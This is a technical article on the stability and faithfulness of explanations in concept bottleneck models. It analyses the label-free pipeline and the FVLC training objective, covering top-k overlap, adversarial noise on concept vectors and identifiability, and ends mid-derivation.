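# Stability and faithfulness of concept explanations in concept bottleneck models

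## Concept bottleneck models and what is asked of their explanations

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of concepts that people can name, such as "hooves" or "bone spur", and then computes the class from those scores alone. Because nothing else passes from the input to the prediction, people read the scores as the reasons for the prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name, though systems for recognising faces and animals used named attributes as early as 2009. The literature has grown quickly since 2020, and the survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) covers two papers from that year and fifty from 2025, most of them about images.

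Explanations are of little use if they change whenever someone rewords a concept or adds imperceptible noise to an image, and the explanations from concept bottleneck models sometimes do. Whether training can make these explanations stable is a separate question from whether stable explanations are faithful.

### The two stages

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image $x$ in two stages. The first, $g$, maps $x$ to a concept vector $g(x)$ with one score per concept. The second, $f$, maps that vector to class scores, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$.

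Knab and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a living room. The first stage gives it 0.6 for brightness, 0.8 for "indoor" and 0.8 for "bed". There is no bed in the picture, but the second stage uses only the scores, so the high bed score pushes the prediction towards "bedroom". A user who spots the mistake can change the bed score to 0.0 and rerun the second stage, which then predicts "living room".

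An explanation added to an ordinary network after training does not let a user change a concept and see how the prediction responds. Koh and colleagues gave the example of a radiologist who might ask whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had found no bone spur. They built models for knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts, and for photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two stages separately, in sequence (fitting $f$ to the scores from a trained $g$), or jointly, with a weight to balance concept errors against class errors.

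However, only the step from concept scores to class is readable, and only if $f$ is simple, so most designers make $f$ linear. How the network gets from pixels to a score of 0.8 for "bed" is as obscure as in any other deep network.

### The label-free version

Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for their training images, and such labels are expensive to collect. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided the need for these labels by taking the concepts from one pretrained model and the evidence for them from another. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out to stabilise this pipeline. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the pipeline as a baseline, but describes such machine-made concept labels as noisy.

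The pipeline starts with a list of concepts. For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter most in recognising it, things often seen around it, and its superclasses. For "horse", the answers include hooves, a saddle and "mammal". They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. They then removed phrases longer than 30 characters and phrases too close to a class name, since "a cat" does not explain why a picture shows a cat. A phrase counted as too close if its text embedding, the vector that a language encoder assigns to it, had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of a class name. They also removed near-duplicates of phrases already on the list (similarity above 0.9) and phrases that matched no training images well. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, this filtering reduced the list from 177 phrases to 147.

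The second step uses CLIP to score every training image against every phrase. CLIP consists of an image encoder $E_I$ and a text encoder $E_T$, trained together so that an image and its caption have nearby vectors in a shared space. The product $P_{ij} = E_I(x_i)\cdot E_T(t_j)$ measures how well phrase $t_j$ fits image $x_i$. These scores replace the missing human labels.

The third step fits the concept layer. A backbone network, which stays frozen, turns the image into features $b(x)$, and a matrix $W_c$ turns the features into concept scores, $g(x) = W_c\,b(x)$. Let $q_j$ be the list of scores for concept $j$ across all training images, and $P_j$ the matching column of CLIP similarities. Training minimises

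$$L(W_c) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot \bar P_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert_2\,\lVert \bar P_j^{\,3}\rVert_2},$$

where $M$ is the number of concepts, the bar means rescaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each entry. Without the cube, each term would be the ordinary correlation between the two lists. With it, the clearest cases dominate: an image three standard deviations above the mean enters as 27, an image one standard deviation above it as 1. The layer therefore has to agree with CLIP mainly about the images that show a concept most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues then drop any concept whose agreement on held-out images stays below 0.45. On CIFAR-10 that removed "a coffee mug" and four others, leaving 142.

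Last comes the class head, a linear layer $W_F$ with offsets $b_F$. With $y_i$ the true class of image $x_i$ and $L_{ce}$ the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, its training solves

$$\min_{W_F,\,b_F}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{ce}\big(W_F\,g(x_i)+b_F,\;y_i\big)+\lambda R_\alpha(W_F).$$

The penalty $R_\alpha$ is almost entirely the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights. Their model for Places365, a dataset of scenes, has 2,202 concepts.

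A prediction with so few active weights is short enough to read, and it can be read in two ways. Oikarinen and colleagues standardise the scores and multiply each by its weight, so that concept $j$ contributes $W_{F,ij}\,g_j(x)$ to class $i$. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also contributed. Lai and colleagues instead rank concepts by score and treat the highest-scoring ones as the explanation. The two readings can disagree because, with some 30 nonzero weights among 2,202 concepts, the highest-scoring concept may well have a weight of zero for the predicted class and so add nothing to that class's score. Comparing the highest scores before and after a perturbation cannot detect this.

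### Three sources of change

Lai and colleagues begin with an image of an operating theatre from Places365. The label-free model classifies it as "operating room", and its top concept is "surgery", followed by "anesthesia" and "medical equipment". When they slightly perturb both the image and the wording of the concept list, the prediction changes to "clean room", a dust-free space like those used to make chips. "Surgery" is no longer among the top concepts. "A large, sterile space" and "a surgical table" now rank highest, and "a laboratory coat" and "a semiconductor plant" appear further down.

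This is one image, picked to illustrate a problem, and it does not show how often the problem occurs. The second list of concepts may accurately explain the second prediction, since the prediction changed along with the concepts and a model that now classifies the picture as a clean room should rank clean-room concepts highest. The failure is in the underlying model, which classifies two versions of the picture differently even though any viewer would call them the same.

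Change can enter the label-free route at three places, the most obvious of which is the image. Pixel noise passes through the backbone and then through $W_c$. Lai and colleagues test this with random noise of standard deviation 0.001 on normalised pixels, which is far too small to see. Knab and colleagues regard this kind of sensitivity as largely inherited from the backbone, and so not specific to concept models.

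The wording of the list is more specific to this design. GPT-3 could as easily have written "hospital equipment" as "medical equipment". Lai and colleagues simulate such variation by having GPT-3 replace 5% or 10% of the words with synonyms and, separately, by adding noise to the text embeddings. Synonyms can matter because the training target for a concept, the column $P_j$, amounts to CLIP's ranking of the training images for that phrase, and those rankings are sensitive to wording. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) ran 190 search queries against about a million video frames, using several versions of CLIP, and compared the results before and after small edits. Synonyms and paraphrases left very little overlap among the top results, and even a full stop at the end of a query had some effect. They studied search, and the top ten of a million frames is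 a harsher test than agreement over a whole column, but the cubed loss does put most of its weight on the images at the top.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on their own method. They generated the whole concept list for ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, a second time. The new list had 4,380 concepts where the old one had 4,523, and accuracy was 71.89% against an average of 71.95%. They present this as a sign of consistency, which is true of accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't reveal changes in the explanations. They acknowledge that for two randomly chosen images, the concepts behind the decision and their weights were "pretty different", although a few concepts, such as "toiletries", appeared both times.

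Explanations can also vary between training runs, because $W_c$ starts from random values even when the images and the concept list are fixed. Statisticians call the models that do about equally well on a task its Rashomon set. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, searched for concept models in this set. They trained several models at once on a shared backbone, rewarding accuracy and penalising similarity between their concept vectors, and obtained models of similar accuracy that relied on different concepts. For example, one model might identify a bird by its wing pattern and another by its beak.

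Feng and colleagues had to deliberately encourage that diversity, though, because by their own account changing the random seed often yields models that rely on much the same internal representations. Their result therefore shows that similarly accurate models can have different explanations, but not that ordinary retraining will produce them. Evidence from deep networks more broadly is also mixed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the random parts of training shape both predictions and explanations, but that shuffling the data and dropout (switching off random units during training) generally left both fairly consistent. For the label-free pipeline, the training run is probably the least well documented of these sources of change.

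*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, since another training run could have produced an equally good model with different internals. To address this, the paper fixes the concept library before training, so that at least the vocabulary stays the same from run to run.

### Faithful, stable and plausible

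An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues for keeping the two separate, using the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier. The generator's output will sound right because it imitates human explanations, but nothing ties it to the classifier's computation. When an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

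Much of the evidence that concept explanations are good concerns their plausibility. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of explanations for 350 images and asked which was more reasonable. About 64% of the answers favoured the concept model over a standard network whose neurons had been labelled automatically. The workers saw the image and five concept names per explanation but not the models' computation, so they could not judge faithfulness.

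Stability is how little the explanation, or the prediction, changes under a small perturbation. A method can easily be stable without being faithful. For example, a method that returns "surgery, anesthesia, medical equipment" for every image is perfectly stable, because no perturbation alters its output. If it is used to explain a classifier that distinguishes beaches from kitchens, its explanations contain no information about how the classifier does so.

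A strict concept bottleneck model cannot fail in exactly that way, because a constant concept vector would force a constant prediction, but it can come close. Suppose the concepts are "indoor", "table", "bed" and "stove", and the scores are (10, 9, 0.2, 0.1) for a bedroom and (10, 9, 0.1, 0.2) for a kitchen. The class head multiplies the bed score by 100 to get the score for "bedroom", does the same with the stove score for "kitchen", and ignores the other concepts. It classifies both pictures correctly, by 20 to 10. Yet the concept vectors differ by only about 1% of their length, and an explanation that lists the two highest-scoring concepts would be "indoor, table" for both pictures, although neither concept affected the prediction. Multiplying the scores by their weights would reveal the problem, because both concepts contribute zero.

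Lai and colleagues accept the general definition of faithfulness and argue that it includes stability, so an explanation should change when someone heavily alters the features that matter and otherwise stay the same. That seems right, but they define a "faithful concept" more narrowly, through four formal conditions, as a concept vector that stays close to an existing model's leading concepts and predictions and preserves both under perturbation. These conditions do not check whether the existing model's leading concepts drove its predictions. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead requires a faithful model to detect its concepts properly and to produce scores free of leakage, meaning information beyond what the concepts stand for. These requirements do not involve perturbation, and a model could meet either paper's standard while failing the other's.

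### Which model to match

When a stabilised model is required to stay close to the original, "the original" could mean either of two models. One is the vanilla model, which is the concept bottleneck model before any training for stability. The other is the standard classifier, a network with the same backbone but no concept layer.

Koh and colleagues used a standard classifier as their control, to measure how much accuracy the bottleneck lost. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses one as a teacher, adding concepts one at a time and looking for candidates where the bottleneck and a black-box model on the same backbone disagree. Lai and colleagues instead match the vanilla bottleneck model, in both explanation and prediction. A standard classifier has no concept vector to compare explanations with, but they could have used one as the reference for predictions. On Places365 they list the standard classifier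 at 48.56% accuracy and the label-free model at 43.63%, so a perfect copy of the vanilla model would keep the whole gap of about five points. It would also keep any flaws in the vanilla model's explanations. If the vanilla model ranked "surgery" first because of something unrelated in the picture, a faithful copy in their sense would also rank it first and keep it there.

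## Four conditions for a faithful concept layer

To specify what a good copy of the vanilla model must do, Lai and colleagues need a way to compare two explanations. They use top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring concepts that two concept vectors have in common. For concept vectors $c$ and $c'$,

$$T_k(c)=\{\,i : |\{j : c_j\ge c_i\}|\le k\,\},\qquad V_k(c,c')=\tfrac{1}{k}\,|T_k(c)\cap T_k(c')|.$$

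A concept belongs to $T_k(c)$ if at most $k$ concepts, including itself, score at least as high as it does. In the operating-theatre picture, the perturbation replaced all three leading concepts, so $V_3=0$. The top-5 overlap is 2/5 because two of the new top three, "a large, sterile space" and "a surgical table", were already in the top five.

Overlap ignores the order of concepts within the top $k$. For example, the vectors (3, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1) have $V_2=1$ although their leading concepts differ. Lai and colleagues write that full overlap preserves the order of the top entries, but this is guaranteed only for $k=1$. Ties at the cut-off also distort the overlap. If two concepts share the highest score, $T_1$ is empty, so the vector has zero top-1 overlap with itself.

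### The definition

FVLC, the model that Lai and colleagues propose, replaces the vanilla concept layer $W_c$ with a new matrix $\tilde W_c$ and keeps the backbone $b$ and the class head $W_F$. The new concept vector is $\tilde g(x)=\tilde W_c\,b(x)$. Let $y(c)$ be the class probabilities that the class head computes from a concept vector $c$, and let $D$ be some distance or divergence between probability distributions. The new layer must then satisfy four conditions for every input $x$:

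| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Similarity of explanation | $V_{k_1}(\tilde g(x),\,g(x))\ge\beta_1$ |
| Stability of explanation | $V_{k_2}(\tilde g(x),\,\tilde g(x)+\rho)\ge\beta_2$ for all $\lVert\rho\rVert\le R_1$ |
| Closeness of prediction | $D(y(\tilde g(x)),\,y(g(x)))\le\alpha_1$ |
| Stability of prediction | $D(y(\tilde g(x)),\,y(\tilde g(x)+\delta))\le\alpha_2$ for all $\lVert\delta\rVert\le R_2$ |

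The overlaps should be high, so $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ should be near 1. The prediction distances should be small, so $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ should be near 0. The radii $R_1$ and $R_2$ set how much noise the model must withstand, and $k_1$ reflects a prior belief about how many leading concepts matter for the prediction.

The vanilla model perfectly satisfies the two conditions that use it as the reference, with $\beta_1=1$ and $\alpha_1=0$. Another model can therefore improve on it only in the two stability conditions.

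The definition also applies only within one concept list, which GPT-3 has generated "at one time". Top-k overlap compares positions in a list, so position 17 must stand for the same concept in both vectors. Replacing "medical equipment" with "hospital equipment" preserves that correspondence, but regenerating the whole list breaks it. The two ImageNet lists that Oikarinen and colleagues obtained, for example, had different lengths. The four conditions therefore do not cover instability caused by regenerating the list.

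Lai and colleagues then combine the thresholds into single values, $\alpha=\min\{\alpha_1,\alpha_2\}$, $\beta=\max\{\beta_1,\beta_2\}$ and $R=\min\{R_1,R_2\}$. The minimum is correct for $R$, since both stability conditions hold within the smaller radius. But to cover both conditions, $\alpha$ has to be the maximum and $\beta$ the minimum. If $\alpha_1=0.01$ and $\alpha_2=0.3$, for example, their formula gives $\alpha=0.01$, but the model guarantees only 0.3 for stability of prediction. The error affects the values used to describe a model but not the method, because training handles each condition with its own loss term.

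### What came from work on attention

Three of the four conditions come from *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on attention, the weights with which a language model combines the words of a text. Lijie Hu, who led that work, is also one of the two lead authors of the FVLC paper. *SEAT* starts from a sentiment classifier that rates "This film is just plain horrible" as negative with 99.9% confidence. Replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" makes the classifier rate the sentence as positive with 59.2% confidence, and also shifts the attention weights.

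Their remedy is a substitute attention vector called SEAT, for "stable and explainable attention". It must give nearly the same prediction as the original attention (within $\gamma$), share most of its top-$k$ entries (at least $\beta$), and give nearly the same prediction when noise is added to it (within $\alpha$, for noise up to $R$). Lai and colleagues kept all three requirements and the formula for top-$k$ overlap, and they also add the noise to the explanation vector. SEAT uses a separate letter for each threshold, which avoids the problem with the minimum and maximum.

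They added stability of explanation. SEAT tests the effect of noise only on the prediction, on the grounds that this "implicitly" indicates stability against perturbations in general. That doesn't follow, because the leading entries can change order while the prediction stays the same. *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later addressed the same gap for attention with SEAT++, an extended definition intended to make the interpretation more stable as well.

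Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, give a related definition of faithfulness for image transformers. It requires a stable explanation and a stable prediction under noise applied to the image, but drops both comparisons with the original model. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, who replicated that work, object that this definition seems to emphasise stability alone, while common usage also includes other criteria. The objection applies less to FVLC, which also requires the new model to stay close to the original. But all four of FVLC's conditions limit change, and none requires the sensitivity to important features that Lai and colleagues also ask for.

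### Same ranking, different prediction

The new model's predictions must also be compared with the old one's, because they can differ even when both models rank the concepts the same way. Lai and colleagues give an example in which the vanilla concept vector is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the new one is (0.9, 0.051, 0.049). The order is the same, so the overlap is 1 for every $k$, but the class head uses the sizes, which are very different.

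They do not specify a class head, but it is easy to construct one under which the prediction changes. For example, the class head could use the first concept's score for class A and twice the second concept's score for class B, and ignore the third concept. The vanilla vector then gives A 0.5 and B 0.6, so the model predicts B. The new vector gives A 0.9 and B 0.102, so the model predicts A.

A small overall change in a concept vector can also change which concepts rank highest. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example for saliency maps, which score the input features by the gradient of the prediction. Of two altered maps for one image, the one closer to the original in norm shares only 36% of the original's top 50 features, while the more distant one shares 92%.

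### Same prediction, different concepts

Different concept vectors can produce identical predictions. With the class head just described, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.9) both give A 0.5 and B 0.6, but the leading concept is the first in one vector and the third in the other. Lai and colleagues are therefore mistaken in remarking that $\alpha_1=0$, meaning identical predictions, implies that the new concept vector equals the old one. SEAT contains the same mistake about attention and $\gamma=0$.

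This is the normal situation whenever concepts outnumber classes. The CIFAR-10 model of Lai and colleagues has 128 concepts and 10 classes, so $W_F$ is a matrix with 10 rows and 128 columns. Changing the concept vector by $v$ changes the class scores by $W_F v$. The requirement $W_F v=0$ is a set of ten linear equations in 128 unknowns, and its solutions form a space of at least $128-10=118$ dimensions. (For class probabilities there is one more free dimension, because adding the same constant to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

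The same freedom applies to the whole layer. If the columns of a matrix $V$ all lie in this space, then $W_F(W_c+V)\,b(x)=W_F W_c\,b(x)$ for every image, so $W_c+V$ is a different concept layer with exactly the same predictions. Lai and colleagues also say that without the other conditions, the best solution for closeness of prediction "is just the vanilla" matrix, but that matrix is only one of infinitely many best solutions.

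The number of free dimensions depends on the dataset. By the same count, at least 724 of 824 dimensions are free on CIFAR-100 and at least 1,837 of 2,202 on Places365. On the bird dataset, where the model has 211 concepts for 200 species, the lower bound is only 11.

This was known for attention before SEAT. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used the same argument to prove that infinitely many sets of attention weights can yield the same output when a text is long enough, which is more than about 64 tokens for the language model BERT. The result generally holds even though attention weights must be positive and sum to one. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports the same thing in practice for recurrent networks, where it was very often possible to construct attention weights that picked out entirely different words but gave effectively the same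 prediction.

Keeping the class head fixed, as in FVLC, is not enough to determine the concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. The task is to tell whether two handwritten digits have an odd sum, the concepts are the digits, and the rule from digits to answer is fixed. A model that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 gets all the answers right but misreads every digit from 2 to 9.

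A trainable class head allows even more. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) constructs a class head that exactly recovers a standard classifier's predictions from random concept scores. The construction assumes that the classifier's final layer is linear and that the backbone features lie in a linear subspace with no more dimensions than there are concepts. The class head reconstructs the features from the random scores and then classifies them as before. FVLC excludes this construction by keeping $W_F$ fixed, but the concepts can still change along the free directions of $W_F$. Of the four conditions, only similarity of explanation limits this change, and it constrains only which concepts are in the top $k_1$.

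### How much noise the leading concepts survive

Stability of explanation has a simple form when the noise can move each score by at most $R$. Sort the scores so that $c_{(1)}\ge c_{(2)}\ge\dots$. The most damaging noise lowers the $k$-th score by $R$ and raises the next one by $R$, which shrinks the gap between them by $2R$. The top-$k$ set therefore survives all such noise exactly when

$$c_{(k)}-c_{(k+1)}>2R.$$

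The inequality is strict because even a tie at the cut-off changes $T_k$. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning for estimated feature importance. If every estimate is off by at most $\eta$, two features can swap ranks only if their true scores lie within $2\eta$ of each other.

The two vectors from the example of Lai and colleagues show how much depends on $k$:

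| Concept vector | Top concept ($k=1$) | Top two concepts ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | gap 0.2, survives $R<0.1$ | gap 0.1, survives $R<0.05$ |
| (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) | gap 0.849, survives $R<0.4245$ | gap 0.002, survives $R<0.001$ |

For $k=1$ the new vector tolerates about four times as much noise as the vanilla one, but for $k=2$ it tolerates a fiftieth as much. In training, Lai and colleagues set noise limits of 0.1 and 0.05 per coordinate for the two stability terms. At $k=2$ even 0.05 is more noise than either vector tolerates, although real concept scores may be on a different scale.

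A threshold $\beta_2$ below 1 allows some concepts to drop out of the top $k$. For $m$ concepts to drop out, the noise must raise $m$ concepts from outside the top $k$ above $m$ concepts inside it, and the concepts nearest the cut-off are the easiest to swap. Ignoring exact ties, this is impossible if $c_{(k-m+1)}-c_{(k+m)}>2R$, and setting $m=1$ gives the original condition.

Lai and colleagues describe $R_1=\infty$ with $\beta_2=1$ as the ideal. No concept vector can meet it under the gap condition, because no finite gap exceeds infinite noise. Their ideal for predictions, $R_2=\infty$ with $\alpha_2=0$, would require a class head whose probabilities do not depend on the concepts.

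A wide gap can also make an explanation more stable without making it more informative. In the earlier bedroom example, the scores are (10, 9, 0.2, 0.1), and the two leading concepts, "indoor" and "table", have zero weight in the class head. The gap below the top two is 8.8, so they stay on top under noise below 4.4. Multiplying the "indoor" and "table" rows of the concept layer by ten changes the scores to (100, 90, 0.2, 0.1), and the top two then stay on top under noise below 44.9. The predictions don't change, and the overlap with the vanilla model is still 1.

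Stability of prediction is harder to improve. FVLC keeps the class head, so noise $\delta$ shifts the class scores by $W_F\delta$ whatever the concept layer is. If the new model's predictions match the vanilla model's exactly, they also match after the same noise, and stability of prediction is unchanged. Improving it requires predictions that differ from the vanilla model's, for example more confident ones. This trades off against the condition that predictions stay close to the vanilla model's, and $\alpha_1$ sets how far they may differ.

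### Noise on the concepts and noise on the image

Both $\rho$ and $\delta$ are noise on the concept vector, not on the image. Lai and colleagues put the noise there because disturbances from several sources all end up changing the concept layer's output. They also argue that finding the worst change to the image would require compute-intensive gradients through the backbone, for a top-k function that is not differentiable.

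It is true that every disturbance has to pass through the concept vector, but this leaves open how large it is when it arrives. Suppose that changing the image by an amount $\varepsilon$ never moves any concept score by more than $L\varepsilon$. An explanation that withstands noise of $R_1$ on each score then withstands any image change up to $R_1/L$. Such an $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. For FVLC,

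$$L\le L_b\cdot\max_j\lVert\tilde w_j\rVert_2,$$

where $L_b$ is the corresponding constant for the backbone and $\tilde w_j$ is the row of $\tilde W_c$ for concept $j$. None of the four conditions bounds either factor.

In the bedroom example, if $L$ was the bound for all four scores, multiplying two rows by ten raises the bound to $10L$. The guaranteed image radius goes from $4.4/L$ to $44.9/(10L)=4.49/L$, so a tenfold gain against noise on the concepts becomes a 2% gain against noise on the image. In their work on saliency maps, Chen and colleagues train for a wide gap between the top features and the rest, and also penalise how fast the feature scores can change with the input.

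A bound of this kind covers only changes to the image. Rewording a concept and refitting the layer changes the row $w_j$, which moves the score by up to $\lVert\Delta w_j\rVert_2\,\lVert b(x)\rVert_2$. To cover changes in wording, the definition would also need a limit on how far a synonym can move that row.

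## The training objective and how it is optimised

A layer either meets each of the four conditions or fails it, but gradient descent needs a quantity that falls gradually as the layer improves. Lai and colleagues therefore turn each condition into a penalty and minimise the weighted sum

$$\min_{\tilde W_c}\ \mathbb E_x\big[\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2+\lambda_3L_3+\lambda_4L_4\big].$$

Write $c=g(x)$ for the vanilla concept vector of an image and $\tilde c=\tilde g(x)$ for the new one. The four terms are:

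| Term | Formula | What makes it small |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $D(y(\tilde c),\,y(c))$ | The new model predicts what the vanilla model predicts |
| $L_2$ | $S_{k_1}(\tilde c,\,c)$ | The leading concepts agree with the vanilla model's |
| $L_3$ | $\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le R_2} D(y(\tilde c),\,y(\tilde c+\delta))$ | Noise on the concept vector hardly changes the prediction |
| $L_4$ | $\max_{\lVert\rho\rVert\le R_1} S_{k_2}(\tilde c,\,\tilde c+\rho)$ | Noise on the concept vector hardly changes the leading concepts (this is the intention) |

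$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p,p')=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/p'_i)$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. $S_k$ is a differentiable substitute for top-k overlap, and it should be small when the overlap is high.

Training changes only the new concept layer $\tilde W_c$. None of the loss terms uses an image's true class, so this stage needs no labels. They don't use CLIP's similarity scores either, so the new layer learns what "surgery" looks like only from the vanilla model.

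Low penalties do not guarantee that the conditions hold. The loss omits the thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and training does not increase the weight of a term when its threshold is violated. The definition also covers every input, whereas the loss is an average, so a layer that keeps the right concepts on only 99 of 100 images can have a low loss and still fail the definition.

Lai and colleagues first write stability of explanation as a condition that the *maximum* overlap over all allowed noise be at least $\beta_2$. This should be the minimum, because zero noise always gives an overlap of 1 (ties aside), so every layer would meet the condition as written. The final loss avoids this error because $S_k$ stands for the negative of the overlap, so its maximum should pick out the noise that gives the least overlap.

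### A substitute for top-k overlap

Top-k overlap changes in jumps. With $k=2$ and the vanilla vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), raising the third score from 0.2 to 0.29 leaves the overlap with the original at 1, but raising it past 0.3 cuts the overlap to 1/2. The gradient is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump, so it provides no direction for a gradient descent update.

The substitute comes from SEAT, the earlier work on attention. Hu and colleagues first considered the sum of absolute differences between the two vectors, and rejected it as too loose because it treats all entries alike. They then restricted the sum to the leading entries. Since the two vectors can have different leading entries, they used both sets:

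$$S_k(c,\tilde c)=\frac{1}{2k}\Big(\sum_{i\in T_k(c)}|c_i-\tilde c_i|+\sum_{i\in T_k(\tilde c)}|c_i-\tilde c_i|\Big).$$

Both papers report that absolute differences worked better in practice than other norms.

This formula measures how far the leading scores have moved, which is different from whether the leading concepts are the same. The earlier pair (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) has a perfect overlap of 1. At $k=2$, however, the leading scores differ by 0.4 and 0.249, and

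$$S_2=\tfrac14\,(0.649+0.649)\approx 0.32.$$

The vectors (0.51, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48) and (0.49, 0.48, 0.51, 0.50) have different top two concepts, so their overlap is 0. But each score differs by only 0.02, so $S_2=0.02$. This pair therefore scores sixteen times better on the substitute than the earlier pair, which shares both top concepts.

It does give a guarantee when the vanilla model's leading concepts are well ahead of the rest. Let $\Delta=c_{(k)}-c_{(k+1)}$ be the gap below the top $k$ in the vanilla vector. Whenever one concept drops out of the top $k$, another takes its place, and for those two to change order their scores must together move by at least $\Delta$. If $m$ concepts drop out, the two sums add up to at least $m\Delta$. Ignoring ties, this gives

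$$V_k(c,\tilde c)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2\,S_k(c,\tilde c)}{\Delta}.$$

A small $S_k$ ensures high overlap only if it is small compared with the gap. In the four-concept example, the gap is 0.01 and $S_2$ is 0.02, so the bound is useless.

The penalty $L_2$ is stricter than the overlap condition it replaces, because it pulls the leading scores towards the vanilla model's actual values even when the ranking is already correct. An advantage is that it penalises changes the overlap condition allows. In the bedroom example with $k=2$, multiplying the "indoor" and "table" scores by ten raises $L_2$ from 0 to 85.5.

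A concept outside both top-$k$ sets contributes nothing to $L_2$. Its score can be anything below the cut-off, at no cost.

### Alternating between noise and weights

Because $L_3$ and $L_4$ each contain a maximum over noise, training has to find harmful noise before it can reduce its effect. Lai and colleagues search for this noise with projected gradient descent, a standard way of finding the most damaging small disturbance to a network. One round of their algorithm goes as follows.

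1. Draw a batch of images and compute how the divergence in $L_3$ changes with the noise $\delta$, averaged over the batch. Move $\delta$ a small step in the direction that increases it. If $\delta$ is now outside the allowed radius, replace it with the nearest point inside. Repeat this $P$ times, with a new batch each time.
2. Do the same for $\rho$ and the substitute in $L_4$, $Q$ times.
3. Draw another batch, hold both noise vectors fixed, and take one gradient step on $\tilde W_c$ to reduce the weighted sum of all four terms.

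The algorithm repeats these rounds $T$ times. In the paper's settings, each search takes ten steps. The step size is 0.02 when the limit is 0.1 per coordinate and 0.01 when it is 0.05, so ten full steps are just enough to move a coordinate from one limit to the opposite one.

That assumes each coordinate moves by the full step size, as in the usual version for per-coordinate limits, which uses only the sign of the gradient. The printed formulas use the gradient itself, which can be much smaller. With the two-class head from the earlier example (the first concept's score for class A, twice the second's for class B), ten such steps would lengthen a small initial $\delta$ by less than 30%, leaving it far from the limit.

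Both noise vectors also have to start at nonzero values, for example random ones. At $\delta=0$, the divergence is between a prediction and itself, so it is zero, its lowest possible value. Its gradient there is also zero, so a search that starts there never moves. The algorithm initialises both vectors but does not specify the values.

The concept layer also starts from random values drawn from a normal distribution, although starting from the vanilla layer $W_c$ would make $L_1$ and $L_2$ zero immediately. The random start has lasting effects because $L_1$ and $L_3$ give no gradient along the free directions of the class head. Only $L_2$ can correct the starting values along those directions, and it acts only on concepts in one of the two top-$k_1$ sets.

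#### One noise vector for many images

In the loss, the maximum is inside the average, so each image should face its own worst noise. The algorithm instead looks for a single $\delta$ and a single $\rho$ that do the most damage on average, and then applies them to a batch that may contain none of the images used in the search. Hu and colleagues had done the same for attention. For any measure of damage $h$,

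$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb E_x\,h(x,\delta)\ \le\ \mathbb E_x\,\max_{\delta}\,h(x,\delta),$$

and the difference can be large. Suppose one image scores 0.50 for "bed" and 0.49 for "sofa", and another scores 0.49 and 0.50. Noise of 0.01 per score can reverse either ranking. But lowering "bed" and raising "sofa", which reverses the first, makes the second more secure. No shared noise can reverse both, so the average top-1 overlap never falls below 1/2, while noise chosen separately for each image brings it to 0. A layer that withstands the shared noise has passed an easier test than the definition sets.

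### Why the term for stable explanations has no gradient

$L_4$ is meant to keep the leading concepts in place under noise. Substituting $\tilde c$ and $\tilde c+\rho$ into the formula for $S_k$ gives

$$S_k(\tilde c,\tilde c+\rho)=\frac1{2k}\Big(\sum_{i\in T_k(\tilde c)}|\rho_i|+\sum_{i\in T_k(\tilde c+\rho)}|\rho_i|\Big).$$

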